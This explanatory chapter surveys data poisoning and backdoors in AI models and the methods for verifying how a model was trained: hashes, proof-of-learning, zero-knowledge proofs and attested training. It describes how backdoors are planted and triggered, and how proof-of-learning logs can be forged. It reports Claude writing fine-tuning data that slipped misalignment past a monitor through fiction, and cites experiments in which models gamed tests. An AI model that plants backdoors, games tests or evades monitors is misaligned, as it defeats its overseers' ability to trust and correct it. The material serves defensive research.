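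The hash has to cover the picture itself. LAION had already published hashes for one version of its list, but they covered only the web address and caption, so a replaced picture would have passed. The download script also has to check the hash. Two older face datasets came with picture hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them.

The drawback of a strict hash check is that websites routinely resize and recompress their pictures. Carlini and colleagues had an original copy of Conceptual Captions 3M, which has 3.3 million pictures, and downloaded it again five years later. About 2.9 million pictures were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would have rejected the other 1.8 million, almost all of them presumably harmless. A perceptual hash, which stays the same when a picture changes only slightly, would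 keep more of them. But an attacker can design a poisoned picture to match a perceptual hash, much as someone repackaging a model could hide malicious changes within a tolerance for nearly identical files.

Wikipedia could hold each snapshot back for a day and apply the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. According to the researchers, editors catch about 50% of vandalism within five minutes and 90% within a day. Neither remedy works well for Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that is a common source of training text, because it has no trusted first copy to compare with and no editors.

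Even where hashes work, they only confirm that a download matches what the maintainer collected. If a page was already poisoned when the maintainer collected it, every later download that matches the hash will be poisoned too.

### 250 documents

Researchers used to express the amount of poison an attacker needs as a percentage of the training data. One earlier experiment used 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (the pieces a tokenizer splits text into), that would be 260 million poisoned tokens, which made large models look hard to attack.

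In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the percentage of poisoned training data is the right measure. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, on about 20 tokens of text per weight, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

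The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. Souly and colleagues measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output, and counted an increase of more than 50 as success. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested, with the increase exceeding 200 by the end of training.

Those 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-weight model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text, but the extra text made almost no difference.

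The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

The result from Souly and colleagues undermines the assumption that a bigger dataset dilutes a fixed amount of poison until it is harmless, but it doesn't show that 250 documents can make any model do anything. Gibberish is easy to produce and measure, and the other behaviour they tried in pretraining, switching from English to German, isn't much harder. Training an agent to misuse its access only in certain situations might take many more examples. They also didn't test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, though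 further training on clean text gradually weakened the German backdoor. Their largest model was small, with 13 billion weights, less than a fifth as many as the hospital's model.

### How much an auditor would have to read

Suppose 250 of a billion documents are poisoned, and an auditor reads a million of them, chosen at random. Each poisoned document has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being in the sample, so

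> chance of finding none ≈ (1 − 0.001)²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.78

The auditor will most likely find nothing, and checking the sample at a minute per document would take one person about eight years. A 95% chance of seeing at least one poisoned document would require a sample of nearly 12 million, or about a century of work. These odds assume that the auditor recognises a poisoned document on sight.

A program can read all billion documents. A filter that caught 90% of the poisoned documents and wrongly flagged one harmless document in a thousand would leave about 25 of 250 poisoned documents, well below the 100 that were too few for the attack to work in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. It would also discard a million harmless documents. So a mediocre filter applied to everything is more useful than a careful reading of a sample. The attacker can respond by planting 2,500 documents instead of 250,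 or by writing documents that the filter doesn't recognise.

### Traits passed on through numbers

A filter of this kind checks what each document contains. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from training data whose content shows no sign of it. They instructed one model, the teacher, to love cats, and had it write lists of numbers. They removed every answer that contained anything other than numbers and fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the rest. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it was more likely than before to choose cats. The effect required the teacher and the student to start from the same base model.

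Later tests suggest that subliminal learning is real but fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, traced it largely to LoRA, a common method of training adapters. LoRA leaves each table of weights W₀ in the base model as it is and learns two much thinner tables, B and A, whose product it adds:

> W = W₀ + (α/r) × B × A

The rank r limits how complex the change can be, and α scales its size. With the model Qwen2.5-7B, the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks, and the best rank varied by animal. A preference for cats passed on best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, while one for dolphins didn't pass on at any rank. When the researchers trained all the model's weights instead of an adapter, the effect disappeared.

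The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model. One student model, trained on numbers generated by a model with a preference for wolves, mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the system prompt was the same as in training. Without a system prompt, that fell to 13%, compared with 9% for a model that hadn't been trained on the numbers.

The paper's title is a little too strong. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, also saw subliminal learning when they trained all the weights of a different small model, although in most runs it faded before training finished. The link to LoRA is hardly reassuring for the hospital, which uses an adapter. If the company that trained the adapter had supplemented its clinical letters with ones written by another copy of the same base model, reading them all wouldn't reveal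 what else that copy had passed on. The company would have to know which model wrote the letters and how that model had been trained or instructed.

### Clean data that strengthens the poison

Clarke and colleagues mainly studied a stranger effect. They took a teacher that always answered in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to prompts containing the name Michael. A student trained only on these lists never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. After training on the mixture, the student answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

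Extra training doesn't explain the result. The student still didn't answer in German after training on the 5,000 poisoned lists for as many steps as the largest mixture needed. With twenty times as many poisoned lists and no clean ones, it answered in German at most 4% of the time.

The effect doesn't depend on subliminal learning either. In one experiment, the poisoned examples were 19th-century bird names no longer in use, and the trait was answering general questions as if it were still the 19th century. In another, the poisoned examples showed a model gaming the tests it was supposed to pass, under a system prompt that asked it to, and the trait was giving harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. Another experiment used an image classifier, with a white patch as the trigger and a wrong label as the trait.

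| Poisoned examples | Trait, tested with the trigger present | Poisoned data only | With clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists from a German-speaking teacher | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Obsolete bird names | Answers like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Gaming of tests | Gives misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Mislabelled digits with a patch | Reads other patched digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

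The third result involves the most worrying behaviour but has the smallest effect, and the untrained model already gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time.

In the poisoned lists, the number task and the name Michael always occur together, so nothing in the data shows which of them goes with German. Clarke and colleagues suggest that training tends to link German to the task, because it is more prominent, and that the trait therefore doesn't appear in ordinary conversation, where nobody asks for numbers. The clean lists contain the same task without any German influence, so only the name can account for the German influence in the poisoned ones.

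They turned this into a small regression model. With n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, the share of the trait that reaches the student is

> L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

q runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. The researchers chose a = 50 and c = 1,500 as an illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples (q = 1) raises it to 76%. If the clean examples are unrelated (q = 0), L stays at 3% however many are added.

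This reproduces the general shape of the results but not all of them. Another small model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the German backdoor from 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data, which should be impossible under the formula. Clean data can also help the defender. When the poisoned share became very small, adding more clean lists weakened the backdoor again, and earlier studies by other groups found that clean data had no effect or reduced the harm. Apart from the image classifier, Clarke and colleagues tested only two small language models, fine-tuned on data they had designed themselves, and nobody has shown the effect in pretraining.

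Still, it exposes a weakness in an obvious test. A company that buys a dataset might train a small model on it, find nothing wrong and mix the data with its own. In these experiments, this procedure would have missed the backdoor. Testing a model trained on the final mixture would be better, but the tester would still have to find a backdoor without knowing its trigger.

### Training data that passed a screen

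Developers also use AI models to screen training data for anything that might teach bad behaviour. At Anthropic, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested such a screen in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*. They asked Claude, the company's model, to produce fine-tuning examples that would make a small research model misaligned without alerting a monitor like those the company uses in production, and they let Claude practise against the monitor.

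Given enough attempts, it succeeded, mostly by placing the behaviour in fiction and role-play. This is partly understandable, because a filter that rejected every story with a villain's speech would remove a great deal of literature. But earlier work had shown that a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can start to behave badly in general.

The researchers say they deliberately made the game one-sided. An outside attacker would rarely get to practise against a developer's private monitor, and Anthropic uses the monitor as one of several defences. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that attackers could beat such a monitor than that any are doing so now. It also gives defenders examples they can use to improve the monitor.

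### LAION-5B and its descendants

Harmful material sometimes turns up in training data after developers have trained on it. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory searched LAION-5B, which developers had used to train the Stable Diffusion image generators, for child sexual abuse material. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) describes how he used exact and perceptual hashes to look for known images, and classifiers and similarity searches to find new candidates, which outside organisations then checked. He found many hundreds of known images.

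A check like the one Carlini and colleagues proposed would not have helped, because the pictures were already on those pages when LAION collected the addresses. Hashes did help in a different way, because child-protection organisations keep lists of the hashes of known abuse images. Anyone compiling a dataset can check it against these lists before publishing it, but this finds only images that somebody has already reported.

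After the discovery, the developer or user of an image generator would want to know whether its training data included LAION-5B. LAION would want to know who had copied the dataset, who had built other datasets from it and which models they had trained, but no list of these copies, datasets and models existed. Cesarano and Monperrus describe a long tail of image generators derived from the dataset "whose full extent nobody could enumerate". Part of the reason was that people rarely downloaded the largest LAION lists whole and instead used smaller datasets that others had drawn from them, as Carlini and colleagues had noticed in their download logs.

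LAION withdrew the dataset but couldn't recall the copies people had already downloaded. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset had the illegal material too, unless they had taken extraordinary measures to avoid it. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* notes that it is hard to clean an open dataset, or stop its distribution, when no central authority hosts the actual data.

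On 30 August 2024 LAION (2024) released Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version it had prepared with the Observatory and child-protection organisations in Britain and Canada. According to The Decoder, LAION removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 from Thiel's report, and many of them probably no longer worked. People who had built their own datasets from the original could compare them with the new list and delete whatever was missing from it. They could do this without LAION having to find them first, but only if they heard about the new list and made the effort to use it.

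Deleting links does not change a model already trained on the pictures. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Thiel also wanted the "tainted models" withdrawn, and that the company Runway took down an older version of Stable Diffusion. Taking a model down does not remove the copies on private computers.

### What data records contain

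Good records would have made both searches easier. Cesarano and Monperrus describe what a developer can record as data comes in: its source, the time of collection, the filters applied, and the instructions that human labellers followed. Tools such as DVC and lakeFS save the state of a dataset under a fixed reference, so the developer can record exactly which version a training run used. These records have to be made at the time, because repeating the training run can't recover missing ones.

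Two standards from 2024 cover what a dataset's publisher should tell its users. Croissant, from the industry consortium MLCommons, is a machine-readable description of a dataset that lists its files, where to download them, their hashes and how the records inside them are organised. The Data Provenance Standards, from a group of large companies called the Data & Trust Alliance, deal more with origin and permission. They have fields for who issued the dataset, where and when the data originated, the method used to collect or generate it, and which licences and consents apply.

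Neither kind of record tests the content, so a poisoned dataset can have a complete and accurate description. If the file is a list of addresses, its hash covers only the list and not the pictures, as with LAION's early hashes. Someone worried about subliminal learning would also need to know exactly which model wrote any synthetic data and what instructions it had at the time, not just that a machine generated the data.

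Records attached to a dataset also list its sources, but not the datasets and models later derived from it. To find those, someone has to search the records of every later dataset and model, and those records are often missing.

Cesarano and Monperrus argue that SLSA and in-toto can't represent the lineage of AI systems, because a model can have many parents, belong to a chain of several organisations and come from a process that never gives the same result twice. Having many parents seems manageable, since an in-toto record can list the hashes of any number of inputs. The chain of organisations is harder, because one missing record breaks it, as with chained signatures. And since outsiders can't confirm a record by training the model again, they need other evidence that the developer used the listed data and nothing else.

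## From 2023: evidence of how a model was trained

The company that trained the hospital's adapter could publish a signed dataset and a signed adapter, and both signatures could be valid even if it had trained the adapter on different data. The hashes of the data and the weights are computed independently, so showing that the adapter was trained on that dataset requires evidence about the training run.

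An outsider can check how ordinary software was built by rebuilding it and comparing hashes. This rarely works for a trained model, because repeating the training usually gives slightly different weights. Much of the variation arises because computers round when they add, so a sum depends on the order of the additions, which can change between runs.

### Why two training runs differ

A computer keeps a fixed number of binary digits for each number and rounds off the rest. The number 0.1 has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form. In standard 64-bit arithmetic:

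> (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001
>
> 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6

The inputs are the same, but the computer rounds at different points. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) explains how this affects training. A graphics chip (GPU) divides each large sum among thousands of threads. Different types of GPU divide the sum differently, and memory delays can also change the order of the additions.

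Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so a difference in the last digit carries forward and can grow. If every step enlarged the difference by 0.1%, it would be about 22,000 times as large after 10,000 steps.

Srivastava and colleagues trained an image classifier and fine-tuned a small language model on three types of NVIDIA chip. They used the same software, the same random seed (a number that fixes a program's random choices) and settings meant to make results repeatable. Runs on the same type of chip matched exactly, but runs on different types drifted further and further apart.

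The matching runs show that some training is reproducible, although Cesarano and Monperrus describe training as inherently non-reproducible, even on the same infrastructure. Their description is fair for ordinary large training runs.

### Proof-of-learning

If an exact match is too much to ask, a verifier can repeat parts of the run and accept a near match. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed this for settling who owns a stolen model and for checking training that someone else carried out. The trainer keeps a log with four kinds of entry: the weights at regular intervals (checkpoints), the examples used in each step, hashes of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate, which scales how far each step moves the weights. The verifier then works through the log:

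1. Check the starting weights. If the trainer claims to have chosen them at random, a statistical test can show whether they look random. If the trainer started from an existing model, that model needs its own log.
2. Measure the distance between neighbouring checkpoints, and pick the few largest jumps in each pass through the data.
3. Load the checkpoint before each of these jumps and repeat the training steps that follow it.
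4. Accept the jump if the result is within a set tolerance of the next checkpoint.

The verifier concentrates on large jumps between checkpoints because honest training mostly moves in small steps, while a forger who joins unrelated checkpoints creates large jumps. A log of a thousand checkpoints of the hospital's 140 GB original model would take up 140 TB.

Jia and colleagues argued that forging a log would take at least as much computation as training the model. A year later, a group that included several of them showed in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) that it could take almost none. A forger who has the finished weights but never trained the model picks a random starting point, draws a straight line from it to the finished weights, and places checkpoints close together along the line. The forger then reports a tiny learning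 rate in the log and can use any training data.

Suppose the tolerance is 0.008 and the checkpoints are 0.001 apart. When the verifier repeats a step at the claimed learning rate, the weights hardly move and end up about 0.001 from the next checkpoint, within the tolerance. This forgery passes even if the verifier repeats every step in the log.

Another attack exploits the verifier's focus on large jumps. If the verifier repeats five of them per pass, the forger does five real training steps with a high learning rate and makes up the rest. An earlier attack by other researchers was less practical because it worked only if the forger could influence how far apart the checkpoints were.

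Fang and colleagues suggest making the tolerance proportional to the size of the update. In the example above, the repeated update is close to zero, so the tolerance is too, and a gap of 0.001 fails. This rule stopped every attack known at the time. The researchers couldn't prove that it would stop new ones, and concluded that a proof would need a better theory of how deep learning arrives at its solutions.

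### Proof-of-training-data

Proof-of-learning was mainly meant to show that the trainer had done the work. The hospital would care more about which data went into the model. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) addressed that question in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. They assumed a more determined cheat, who might spend more on the deception than on the original training. In their scheme, the trainer gives the verifier all the data, the code and the checkpoints.

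The scheme takes away the trainer's freedom to choose a convenient starting point or order of examples. The trainer has to compute the random seed from the data:

> seed = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r)

H is a hash function, d₁ to dₙ are the training examples, and r is a random number that the trainer picks. The seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the examples, so changing one bit of one example changes the seed and therefore both of these. A cheat therefore can't start with weights close to the finished model's. A cheat also can't design an example to push the weights in a chosen direction, because nobody knows in advance what the weights will be when training reaches that example.

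The verifier also tests whether each checkpoint shows traces of the data that supposedly produced it. For an example d and a checkpoint with weights W:

> M(d, W) = average loss on text kept out of training − loss on d

The loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. M is the average loss on text kept out of training minus the loss on the example, so if these are 3.0 and 2.8, M is 0.2. In experiments with GPT-2 and the Pythia family of language models, M was highest on average at the first checkpoint after the model had trained on an example, then declined as the model partly forgot it. Checkpoints placed along a straight line don't have this peak. The verifier can see the pattern by checking 1% of the examples, which takes about 1.3% as much computation as the original run, not counting any steps the verifier repeats.

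These tests exposed logs that joined two different runs, logs with invented checkpoints and runs that had skipped some of the claimed data. Secretly added data is harder to find, because the verifier can't test for examples it has never seen. Choi and colleagues added data to one segment of a GPT-2 run, either 5% more from a code dataset or 50% more of the usual text. In both cases the weights moved suspiciously far during that segment, and repeating its training confirmed the mismatch.

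A backdoor may need far less data than that. The 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used totalled about 420,000 tokens, which would be less than 0.1% of one segment of the GPT-2 run (about 490 million tokens). The smallest addition that Choi and colleagues tested was more than fifty times larger than those documents combined, and they say their method can't detect inserted backdoors.

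The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts. The data from those attempts doesn't exist before training, so the trainer can't compute a seed from it. A company with a secret dataset may also not want to show it to any verifier, so Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust.

### Making the run repeatable

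Any tolerance for differences between an auditor's training run and the trainer's gives a forger some room to cheat. Srivastava and colleagues aimed to remove that tolerance by making the two runs match bit for bit, even on different types of chip.

In their method, the trainer and the auditor both calculate with 64-bit numbers and round the result of each layer of the model to 32 bits. Rounding removes most differences between chips because these are in the last digits. It fails when two results lie on either side of a rounding boundary. Rounding to whole numbers, for example, would turn 2.4999 into 2 and 2.5001 into 3. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded in doubtful cases, and the auditor copies those decisions.

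With this log, the auditor's weights matched the trainer's exactly for the image classifier (23 million weights) and the language model (117 million). Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The language model's log took up about 20 MB per training step, although the auditor needed at most about one in eleven million of its entries. A dishonest trainer could use the log to choose between slightly different models, but all would come from the declared data and settings, so the trainer couldn't plant a backdoor of their choice this way.

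To find where they disagree, each side builds a Merkle tree by hashing its checkpoints, then hashing those hashes in pairs, and so on until a single hash is left. If the final hashes differ, the two sides work back down the tree to the first checkpoint on which they disagree. With a million checkpoints, this takes about 20 comparisons. A judge then has to repeat only the training between that checkpoint and the one before it to see who is right, which also exposes a false accusation by the auditor.

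The auditor still has to repeat the whole training run, so the method suits settling a dispute better than routine checks. Srivastava and colleagues also left distributed training to future work, although all large models need to be trained across many machines.

An auditor with the same type of chip may not need the rounding log. Software that forces a fixed order of additions can be enough, though it slows training. This is probably the most realistic option for the hospital's adapter, because an adapter takes little compute to train and an auditor could rent the right chip for a few hours. But the adapter's maker would have to let the auditor see the clinical letters.

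### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof would let the company keep its letters private, because it convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Many such proofs depend on commitments, which Balan, Learney and Wood (2025) describe in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*. A commitment hides a value and prevents the person who made it from changing that value later.

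Take a model with a single weight w, which predicts y as w × x. Here is one training step with w = 2, x = 3, y = 9 and a learning rate of 0.1:

> prediction: p = w × x = 6
>
> error: e = p − y = −3
>
> gradient: g = e × x = −9
>
> new weight: w′ = w − 0.1 × g = 2.9

The trainer commits to all seven numbers and has to prove that they satisfy the four equations. For each equation, subtract the right side from the left, which should leave zero, and call the four results z₁ to z₄. The verifier picks a random number t, and the trainer proves that

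> z₁ + z₂t + z₃t² + z₄t³ = 0

If the trainer claims that the new weight is 5, then z₄ is 2.1 and the sum is 2.1t³, which is zero only if t is zero. For any false claim, at most three values of t make the sum zero, and the verifier chooses t from so many numbers that picking one of them is practically impossible. The trainer can prove the sum from the commitments without opening them. Real systems are much more complex, but many use random checks like this.

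Proving how a model was trained takes a lot of computation. Srivastava and colleagues note that practical systems for doing this had handled only simple methods such as logistic regression, which learns one weight for each input feature. One of these systems needed at least 72 seconds for a single pass through about 262,000 examples. Neural networks were much harder. A 2024 system by Abbaszadeh and colleagues took 22 minutes to prove one training step on 16 images for an image classifier with 10 million weights. Srivastava and colleagues' method proved the same step in about 6 seconds.

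Proving only the training of an adapter should take less computation, because the base model's weights don't change. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports a proving time of 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step, and less than a fifth of a second to check the final proof. Proving a thousand steps would therefore take about five to nine hours, which would be practical for a maker of medical adapters. But the paper contains long passages on unrelated subjects such as Wi-Fi sensing, and its timings need confirmation from another group.

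The largest model in published work of this kind appears to be the 13-billion-weight model in *zkLLMPoT* (2026). Proving took 130.6 seconds, compared with 15.7 seconds for a model about a hundredth of the size. For mid-sized models, more than half the proving time went on softmax, a function that turns scores into proportions and doesn't reduce neatly to additions and multiplications.

Although the paper's title refers to a proof of training, these timings are for a "forward certificate", which covers the model's calculation of its predictions. A training step also calculates how to change each weight and then changes it. Proving even the forward part would be far too slow for a whole training run. If a certificate covers 512 tokens, as in the paper's other timings, a 13-billion-weight model trained on 260 billion tokens would need about 500 million certificates. A single prover would take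 about 2,100 years to produce them. Many machines could share the work, but proving would still take far more computation than training.

### Proving a link to an approved dataset

Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025), in *ZKPROV*, avoid most of this computation by leaving the training steps out of the proof. An authority, such as a hospital's data office, approves a dataset and signs a description of it. The model's owner commits to the weights, and the proof ties the model's answer to those weights and to the signed dataset, without revealing either. The paper reports that generating a proof takes less than a second.

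*A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a proof of training as certifying that the weights result from running the declared procedure on the committed data. If the proof covers every step from the starting weights to the finished ones, the trainer could not have added other examples. But as Namazi and colleagues point out, the proof doesn't show that anyone approved the data.

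*ZKPROV* covers the approval of the data and offers a statistical guarantee that the approved data went into the model. It does not guarantee that nothing else did, because the proof does not cover the training steps, where extra examples would enter. That missing guarantee matters more to the hospital, since 250 poisoned documents could do harm however many approved letters were also used.

### Attested training

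A trusted execution environment offers another way to keep the data private. This is a protected area of a processor that can sign a statement of which software it is running. An attested training run could work as follows:

1. The protected area loads a published training program, and the chip records the program's hash.
2. The program computes the hash of the dataset as it reads it.
3. The program trains the model and computes the hash of the finished weights.
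4. The chip signs a statement containing all three hashes.

Peng and colleagues rate the extra running time as low for trusted hardware and moderate to high for zero-knowledge proofs. But with trusted hardware, the verifier has to trust the chip's maker and trust that the chip's keys are secret. Researchers have broken such hardware before, and Srivastava and colleagues warn that an attacker who extracts the signing key from even one GPU destroys the guarantee for everyone.

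According to Akgül and colleagues, trusted hardware alone can't establish which data a trainer used. That is true if the chip attests only to the program. If the program also hashes everything it reads, as in step 2, the signed statement identifies the data. Verifiers then have to read the program carefully enough to be sure it can't take in data any other way.

A developer can sign its own account of a training run without special hardware. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, list what the account should include: the versions of the data and code, the software environment, the settings, the type of chip, the start and end times, and the hashes of the logs and the finished weights. They propose a gate that would check these records before a model enters a company's systems and quarantine any model whose records are missing. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* is a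 position paper and doesn't measure how well the gate works.

### Hashing the steps that repeat

Only part of the work that produces a model is hard to repeat. Cesarano and Monperrus therefore propose checking the repeatable steps with ordinary hashes and using attestation only for the training itself. For the hospital's adapter, this could look as follows:

| Step | How an outsider checks it |
|---|---|
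| Clean the clinical letters with a script | Run the same script and compare hashes |
| Cut the text into tokens | Run the same tokenizer and compare hashes |
| Train the adapter | Check the attestation |
| Save the weights in another format | Convert them again and compare hashes |

The attestation for the training step has to include hashes of the tokenized data that went in and the weights that came out. Otherwise someone could swap a file between two steps. With those hashes, anyone who repeats the cleaning or conversion step could discover tampering in it, so the attestation has less to cover.

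This requires good records, as Liu and Tsai found with quantization, which Cesarano and Monperrus also list as a repeatable step. The outsider also needs the letters themselves to repeat the cleaning, so private data remains an obstacle.

Cesarano and Monperrus mention statistical checks as an alternative for the training step. Researchers would work out how much honest runs vary, and a verifier would accept any result within that range. This approach calls for caution, because the forged logs in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* passed by staying inside a range meant for honest variation.

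### Does attestation only move the trust?

The main objection to attestation is that people who can't verify a model end up trusting whoever signed the statement about it. Cesarano and Monperrus raised this objection about signed provenance in general.

The objection is strongest against a record that the developer signs itself. An attacker who controls the training cluster can run altered code and still sign the usual record with the developer's key. Attestation by a chip would expose this attack, because altered code has a different hash from the published program. The attacker would instead have to break the chip or tamper with the data before the program hashed it.

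A client who has auditors repeat a training run must trust those auditors, but can hire several. With Srivastava and colleagues' method, one honest auditor is enough to detect a dishonest run. A zero-knowledge proof of the full computation doesn't need an attestor to vouch for the run, but it relies on mathematical assumptions and on software without serious bugs. Some systems also need a trusted party to set up the public parameters, as Balan and colleagues note.

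The objection is correct about attestation, but moving trust can still be worthwhile, depending on whether the attacker the hospital is worried about can also control the attestor. A hospital has little reason to think that a chip maker would conspire with a small adapter company, and several independent auditors are harder to bribe than one. In 2026 the choice was still limited for large models because, as Cesarano and Monperrus found, attestation by trusted hardware didn't yet exist at the scale of the biggest training runs.

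### An honest run on poisoned data

None of these methods catches a trainer who poisons the dataset, declares the poisoned version as the training data and then follows the declared procedure exactly. The log is genuine, the auditor gets the same weights, the chip signs a true statement and the zero-knowledge proof is valid. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar limit for programs that fetch data from the web. A trusted computer can show that a weather report came from a particular site, but not that the report was right.

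Approving a dataset helps only if the reviewer can recognise poisoned data. Someone who checks clinical letters for errors would probably miss a rare trigger phrase, and subliminal learning leaves no signs in the text for a reviewer to find.

Evidence about training still makes this kind of cheating riskier because it ties the trainer to one exact dataset. If the model later misbehaves, investigators with access can search that dataset, and the trainer can't give them a clean one instead. A zero-knowledge proof hides the data from everyone, including the people most likely to find the poison, so a buyer who accepts one should also get the trainer to agree in advance to open the data to investigators if something goes wrong.

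## From 2024: testing what a model does

When an honest developer trains on poisoned data, the backdoor ends up in the weights. The hospital has its model's weights, so it can test them without knowing who trained the model or on what. Ordinary accuracy tests are a poor way to find backdoors, because an attacker can build a backdoored model that does well on them.

### BadNets

In 2017 Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg trained an image classifier to recognise American street signs. It did well on ordinary photographs, but it classified stop signs with a particular sticker as speed limit signs. They called such a network a BadNet. Customers who hire another company to train a model usually test it on examples they have kept back. None of those examples would show the sticker, so the model would pass.

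The researchers also retrained the network to recognise Swedish signs, as a customer might when adapting a downloaded model. The backdoor survived in a weaker form, reducing the new model's accuracy by 25% on average when the trigger was present.

### Undetectable backdoors

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that even a better test can't always find such a backdoor. Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it slightly alter any customer's application, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it.

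One version of the attack works on any classifier and uses a digital signature. The altered model checks whether the small details of an application contain a valid signature, and changes its decision if they do. If the bank can only submit applications and see the answers, it would have to forge a signature to find even one application on which the altered model differs from the original. Seeing other doctored applications wouldn't help it make a new one. But a tester with the weights might notice the part of the model that checks signatures.

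The other version hides the backdoor even from someone who has the weights and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for two simple kinds of model, random Fourier feature models and ReLU neural networks with a single hidden layer. Both start from a large set of random numbers. The dishonest trainer uses the agreed data and algorithm but draws the random numbers so that they contain a hidden pattern.

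The proof depends on three assumptions:

- The trainer controls the random numbers.
- The tester has a realistic amount of computing time.
- Certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. For random Fourier features, the problem concerns lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. For the ReLU networks, it is finding a small, fully connected group hidden in a large random network.

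The proof for testers with full access doesn't cover today's language models, because they have many layers and learn nearly all their weights during training. It also doesn't show that anyone has planted such a backdoor in a real product. Later theory does cover more kinds of models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites one extension to pretrained image models and another to a class of deeper networks, where even unlimited computing time wouldn't expose the backdoor. All of these results assume that the attacker constructs the weights.

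Goldwasser and colleagues suggest preventing the trainer from choosing the random numbers, a defence that doesn't require finding the backdoor. Choi and colleagues' method, in which the training data help determine the random seed, would give a trainer much less freedom to choose these numbers.

### What poisoned data can install

An attacker who can only poison the training data is in a weaker position. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, calls the rule that decides whether an input is a trigger the verifier, and considers attackers who teach the model this rule only through labelled examples. Let S be the attacker's examples, each marked as a trigger or not. Then define

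> h(x) = 1 if the model trained on S shows the backdoor behaviour on input x, and 0 otherwise

If the attack works, h recognises triggers, so a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and get a working trigger detector. If nobody can learn the rule from examples in a reasonable time, the model can't learn it from the poisoned data either, and the attack fails.

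Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using rules that depended on a secret key. Both the attacker and the defender succeeded when the key was easy, but neither did better than chance when it was cryptographically hard.

This is encouraging in theory but of limited use to the hospital, because the defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, and someone who has just downloaded a model has none. The argument also does not cover attackers who write the backdoor directly into the weights, so it applies better to an outsider who poisons a developer's data than to a dishonest developer.

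### What a million tests can rule out

Suppose the hospital tests its model on n randomly chosen letters and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible:

> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After a million tests without a failure, the hospital can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in a million. At 1,000 letters a day, that means at most about one bad letter a year. The result is useful for accidental faults if the test letters resemble the real ones and someone would notice a failure.

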